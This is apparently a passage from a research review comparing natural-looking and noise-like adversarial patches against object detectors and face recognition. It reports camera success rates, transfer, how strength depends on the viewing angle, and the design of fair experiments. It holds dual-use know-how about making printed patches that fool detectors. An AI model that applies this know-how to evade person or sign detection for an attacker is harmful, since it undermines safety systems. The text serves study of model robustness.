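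Their analysis of the video frames suggests that printability mattered. The odds of success with the least printable colours in the test were about a third of those with the most printable. But the designs also differed in other ways, and studies that varied the printability penalty directly found little effect. If printable colours were the cause, an attacker could get the same benefit by restricting an abstract pattern to those colours.

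Zhou and colleagues found a similar reversal with patches held in front of the chest. They took 9,681 photographs at distances of one to four metres and angles of up to 90 degrees, and ran them through YOLOv2.

| Patch | Success rate on camera (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 5.03 |
| Repeating abstract texture | 12.72 |
| Thys and colleagues' noise | 13.57 |
| Hu and colleagues' GAN pictures | 8.32 and 19.43 |
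| Zhou and colleagues' pictures | 22.60 and 26.33 |

In image files, the noise patch was far stronger against the same detector, with an mAP of 4.69% compared with about 30% for Zhou and colleagues' picture. Optimising the picture against five detectors may have helped it lose less strength on camera. The team did not photograph their own patch with *λ* = 0, the one comparison that would show how much naturalness weakens the attack outside an image file.

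### Smoothness and transfer

Natural pictures tend to be smoother than noise, and smoothness can help a patch keep working when the image or model changes. A moderate penalty on speckle made Woo and Lee's strips around a car much more effective. The strips were still abstract patterns, so a patch can be smooth without looking like a natural picture.

Restricting how a patch looks can also help it transfer to other models, by keeping the optimiser from exploiting quirks of the substitute model. But making the patch a recognisable picture is not enough. Xiao and colleagues' patches against face recognition transferred well when made from generated faces but badly when made from generated cars.

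Irshad and colleagues suggest another reason why some attacks transfer well. They split each attack's changes into waves and used entropy to measure how evenly the waves were spread over different directions. The entropy was 4.5 for laser beams, 10.4 for shadows, 14.2 for reflected light and 16.5 for simulated wear. Average transfer rates on their smaller collection of signs rose in the same order, at 21%, 22%, 25% and 32%. Four attacks are too few to show that the spread of directions is the cause, and a pattern doesn't have to look natural to have high entropy.

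### How strength depends on the scene

All these comparisons give strength as one number, but a patch's strength changes with the view. In Yuan and Zhang's physical test, success ranged from 0.19% to 66.89% depending on distance and angle. That range is far wider than most differences between natural and unnatural patches, so two teams could rank the same patches in opposite orders if they tested from different positions. Zhou and colleagues' own picture did best from the front in their test, but a GAN picture and the abstract texture beat it at 90 degrees.

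Yuan and Zhang built 3D reconstructions of real scenes from photographs. They optimised each patch for a single starting view, fixed it to an object in the reconstruction, and rendered 2,457 views per scene, varying the camera's position, direction and zoom. They checked the method against their printed patches. The overall success rate was 45.96% in the reconstruction, close to the real 45.26%, but the reconstruction overestimated success at three metres or more. The rate for nearly head-on views at that distance was 42.17% in the reconstruction and 24.70% in reality.

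Attacks succeeded most often near the starting view and less often as the camera moved away. Tilting the camera sideways had little effect because the patch kept its shape and size in the image. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at steep angles and long distances. On driving scenes, the results were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Two detectors were also vulnerable from different views.

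Yuan and Zhang also compared ways of making the patch, using targeted attacks on classifiers. Patches made without expectation over transformation almost never worked away from the starting view. Most of the improvement came from training on changes of angle, position and size, while training only on blur or camera noise barely helped.

Yuan and Zhang found that a penalty on strong colours barely reduced the range of views in which the patch worked. An attacker could therefore make a pattern less glaring and keep nearly the same range. The fainter pattern would still be abstract, though, and Yuan and Zhang did not test recognisable pictures.

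### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would run one program at several values of its naturalness weight, including zero. Every patch would have the same area and shape, and the program would be able to move either all of them or none. The attacker would have the same access each time, either full knowledge of the model or the same limit on queries, counting those spent on failures. The program would apply the same smoothing, printable colours and simulated views at every weight. Otherwise the natural patches might do better because they are smoother or easier to print.

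The researchers would need to repeat each run from several starting points. Hu and colleagues' dog patches varied with a standard deviation of 4.44 mAP points across three starts. With that much variation, a 5-point difference would equal two standard errors only after about seven runs per setting. If the researchers print only the best of several designs, they should choose from the same number at every weight.

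Each patch would then go through three tests: in image files on the model used to make it, in image files on models the program never used, and on camera at distances and angles fixed in advance. Testing an unoptimised picture and a plain square as well would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the scene. People would rate how ordinary the same patches look in the same photographs, because a formula for resemblance can't measure that.

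The first test also checks the search. With full knowledge of the model and everything else equal, a natural patch can match the best unrestricted patch but can't beat it. If the natural patch does better by more than chance would explain, the search has missed the best unrestricted patch, and the researchers should improve the search before drawing any conclusion about naturalness.
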